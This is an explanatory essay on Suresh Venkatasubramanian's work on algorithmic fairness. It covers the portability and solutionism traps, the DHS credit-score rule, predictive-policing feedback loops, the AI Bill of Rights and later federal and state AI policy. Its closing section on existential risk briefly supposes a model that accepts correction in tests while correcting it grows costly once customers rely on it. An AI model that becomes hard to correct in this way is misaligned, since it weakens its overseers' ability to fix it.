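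Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness, says that writing it disillusioned him. He mainly argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, so looking for it in the algorithm is a category error. In Kentucky, for example, white defendants gained more than Black ones when judges began to use risk scores for bail. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in mixed urban ones; within any one county, the two groups gained about equally. Testing only the formula would have missed this. Friedler and colleagues could reply that the judge is part of the path from traits to decisions, and their framework can include one. But you would then need to study judges and counties, and the theorems wouldn't help much with that.

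Narayanan also draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and discover them only by choosing between actual policies. If Lindblom was right, a college will find it hard to settle what it believes about ability before it chooses a method, and may first have to see who would get in under each one. Narayanan still wants officials to make their goals explicit, but thinks they may have to do so while the model is being built and tested.

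Venkat had written that arguments about fairness come down to beliefs, but in these posts he didn't ask whose beliefs should win. The 2016 paper mostly leaves that choice to the admissions office or the algorithm's designer. Green, Hu and Narayanan want democratic deliberation. When Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an area that qualified. Narayanan thinks the public, rather than scholars with a definition, should decide how much of that disparity Amazon must correct.

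This leaves the 2014 test useful as a warning, which is roughly the role Narayanan would give any measure of fairness. He supports his charge that computer scientists leave out the social setting to get a clean problem by citing a 2019 paper that Venkat and Friedler wrote with Andrew Selbst and others. That paper also named the portability trap.

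## How did the writing move from research into policy?

In November 2018 Venkat published "Should credit scores be used for determining residency?", about a plan by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). American immigration officers can refuse permanent residence to people they think likely to become a "public charge", meaning someone who depends on the government for support. DHS wanted officers to consider more kinds of benefits, including help with food, housing and medical care. It also wanted them to use applicants' credit reports and scores as evidence of whether they would be self-sufficient.

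A typical American credit score estimates how likely someone is to fall seriously behind on a bill in the next two years or so. It is based on past borrowing and repayment, and leaves out income and savings. Suppose one applicant earns $80,000 a year and has large savings, but has refused to pay a hospital bill she thinks is wrong. Another has no job, lives on money from his brother and pays off a small credit card every month. The second applicant may well have the higher score. A lender might be right to prefer him, but if his brother stops sending money, he is the one who will need public help.

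DHS partly answered this by saying that officers would weigh the score alongside an applicant's age, health, education and income, and would not penalize newcomers for having no score yet. But weak evidence helps only if officers know how much weight to give it. Lenders can check their scores against millions of past loans. To do the same, DHS would have needed records of how often immigrants with each score later relied on benefits.

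Venkat also had a moral objection to the proposal, which he kept separate from the technical one. Someone who wants very strict limits on immigration can still agree that a credit score is a poor way to predict who will rely on benefits. And if DHS found a measure that predicted this accurately, the technical objection would disappear, but you could still think it wrong to turn people away for being poor.

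DHS kept credit scores in its August 2019 final rule and began applying the rule in February 2020, after the Supreme Court lifted lower courts' orders against it. The Biden administration abandoned the rule in March 2021, and its own 2022 rule left credit scores out. In November 2025 DHS proposed to repeal the 2022 rule and give officers more discretion.

### The portability trap

Venkat called the mistake the portability trap, a term from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper he had written with Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler and Janet Vertesi and was about to present. The trap is reusing a tool built for one social setting in another where its assumptions fail. Computer scientists fall into it easily because reuse is usually good practice in their work. For example, a program that sorts playing cards can also sort exam marks, because sorting doesn't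 depend on what the numbers stand for.

A fairness tool designed for one setting may not work in another. If a firm adjusts its hiring software until men and women pass at equal rates, that may help the women, because being hired is a benefit. If a police force uses the same tool to choose whom to search, it can equalise the rates by searching more people from the group it used to leave alone. That satisfies the formula but doesn't help anyone who was already being searched without good reason. Venkat's test for disparate impact used a threshold from guidelines for employers, so this concern applied to his earlier work too.

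*The Fairness Field Guide* summarises the paper's other traps as modelling only part of the system that has to be fair (framing), expecting mathematics to settle what fairness means (formalism), overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it (ripple effect), and assuming that the best solution must involve technology (solutionism). Phenomenal World's *Context Allocation* placed the paper among critiques of fairness tools rather than attempts to design them. Venkat was doing both, and the conference programme on FAccT's site also lists a comparison of technical methods for making machine learning fairer, which he wrote with Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and three others.

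The traps also give computer scientists a reason to speak up about policy. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which applies them to several branches of AI research, argues that technical people need to be able to contest proposed standards in public. Otherwise, the law may interpret systems before anyone has properly worked out what they do in society. Venkat's post on credit scores was a small example of such a public challenge, written before DHS had made its final decision.

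### From repairing a tool to asking whether to use it

In January 2018, ten months before the post on credit scores, Venkat and his colleagues took a more traditional approach to another government tool, software that predicts where crime will occur. They explained in a blog post why the software goes wrong and how to fix it.

Police mostly discover crimes in the places where they look. If two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second, software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 of the next 100 patrols to the first district and 40 to the second. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, the police record six more in the first district and four more in the second. The totals are now 66 and 44, so the software keeps sending 60% of patrols to the first district, and the new data seem to confirm that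 it was right. If the first district does have slightly more crime, its share of patrols keeps growing until it gets nearly all of them.

The fix is to count each crime found for less in a district that the police visit more. If a crime counts as 0.4 in the first district and 0.6 in the second, the first district's six crimes and the second's four add the same amount, 2.4, to the record, and the patrols slowly even out.

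This is a neat solution, and a police force that insists on using such software would do better with it. But it falls into the solutionism trap by assuming that the police should send patrols wherever the software predicts crime, and adjusting the weights can't correct that assumption. If residents of the first district mostly need street lighting or a drug clinic, sharing out the patrols more accurately won't give them either.

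By then Venkat was spending a lot of time with people outside computer science who had to deal with such tools. In December 2018 he went to Harvard Law School to help specialists in the laws of war understand machine learning. The following May he attended an Amnesty International event in the Netherlands on predictive policing. In July 2019 a journalist interviewed him about immigration agents who were using facial recognition to search driving-licence databases. That October he went to the first meeting of a research council that a Pennsylvania court had set up to discuss risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. He was also teaching a course on ethics in data science, which he and Kaitlin Pettit presented at a student philosophy conference that month.

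### "Transitions" and the White House

In "Transitions" (May 2021), Venkat announced his moves to the White House's OSTP and to Brown, and criticised computer science for using neutrality as a defence. The credit-score proposal shows the problem with that defence. A score is calculated the same way for everyone, but somebody made a non-neutral choice to predict missed payments, and somebody else made another to use the prediction on immigrants. The criticism applies much less to the geometry he used to write about, because a proof that a method finds nearly the best *k* centres holds whatever the points represent.

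At OSTP he became assistant director for science and justice, in a new division led by the sociologist Alondra Nelson. She described its plans in Brookings' *Creating a Tech Equity Agenda to Advance American Democracy* (2021), a public conversation that October. She and Eric Lander, OSTP's director, had just proposed in *Wired* a bill of rights for an automated society. They argued that a gap had opened between the country's values and its technology, and that some people were suffering as a result.

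Nelson thought governments had too often left science and technology policy to experts, so OSTP had asked the public for information about biometrics, systems that draw conclusions from people's faces or bodies. It chose biometrics because the tools were changing fast and organisations were adopting them quickly. She conceded that the request was fairly technical, so OSTP also planned listening sessions for people who were not computer scientists. She did not yet know what the final product would be.

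Venkat's 2016 paper had mostly left institutions to choose between beliefs about fairness. At OSTP, he was part of an attempt to involve many more people in that choice through consultation, though officials still decided what to do with the answers.

In October 2022, OSTP published the result, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Venkat helped write. It sets out five protections. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should respect people's privacy. People should know when a system is being used on them and why it reached its result, and they should be able to turn to a person instead where appropriate. Two of its points resemble arguments in the traps paper. The Blueprint warns against reusing data in new contexts, and describes records of people's financial troubles as especially sensitive. It also says that testing may lead to a decision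 not to deploy a system, or to withdraw it. Nelson, speaking earlier at Brookings, had instead emphasized that technology that reinforces bias has to be redesigned.

The Blueprint was never legally binding on firms or agencies. The Trump administration has not adopted it, and it is now on the archived Biden White House website. Its ideas had more practical effect when other officials wrote them into rules.

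### @geomblog after the blog

*A list of most theory blogs* (2022), published on a complexity theory blog eight months after "Transitions", includes The Geomblog. This is weak evidence that Venkat was still writing it, because no later post could be found and a single post from May 2021 may have been enough to satisfy the list's "2021 rule" for inclusion. The blog's name has lasted longer on social media. Venkat was using @geomblog on Twitter by 2016 and later used it on Bluesky too.

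In March 2024 he wrote a thread under that name about new rules for federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, had told them to take precautions with any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. They had to test it in realistic conditions, keep monitoring it, and look for and reduce discrimination. An agency that could not do this by December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The rules required most of the federal government to do much of what the Blueprint had recommended to everyone.

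Opponents argued that the rules would slow agencies down. A benefits office with an outdated computer system might put off a useful improvement because of the paperwork, and its applicants would wait longer. The Trump administration took this view and replaced the rules in April 2025. Its version still requires testing, human oversight and a way to appeal when AI has a large effect on people, but it drops the specific duties on discrimination, the part closest to Venkat's research.

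In a May 2025 thread, Venkat discussed a clause that House Republicans had put into a budget bill, which would bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. He called the idea disastrous and explained why. The clause covered "automated decision systems" as well as the newest chatbots, so it applied to the kinds of software he had studied since 2014. For example, New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias, and the auditors calculate the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule. The clause would have suspended that requirement, and Congress had passed no national law to replace it.

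Supporters of the ban argued that a company selling software across the country could face fifty sets of rules. Large companies can afford lawyers in every state, but a firm with ten employees can't. Some also feared that the rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. They could also point out that the clause left general laws in place, so a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination, but the applicant would first need some reason to suspect the software, and an audit is one of the few ways to get one. The argument about fifty sets of rules is stronger, but it is a much better reason for Congress to pass a national law than for having no specific rules for a decade.

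The House passed the bill with the clause, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Existential risk

The traceable Geomblog posts are about harms to particular people, such as an immigrant with a poor credit score or a job applicant with a gap in her career. The Blueprint has much the same focus. None of the posts discusses existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people.

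Researchers who take existential risk seriously don't deny those harms. In May 2023 hundreds of them, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An auditor can find bias in a hiring program by looking at the people it has already rejected. There would be no past cases of a catastrophe that nobody recovers from, so people trying to prevent one would have to act on less evidence.

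The traps are relevant to this research too. *AI Development for the Public Interest* found that AI safety researchers pay some attention to ripple effects, but only in a narrowly formal way. For instance, a laboratory might show that its model accepts correction in every test without considering how customers will behave once they rely on the model and correcting it has become expensive.
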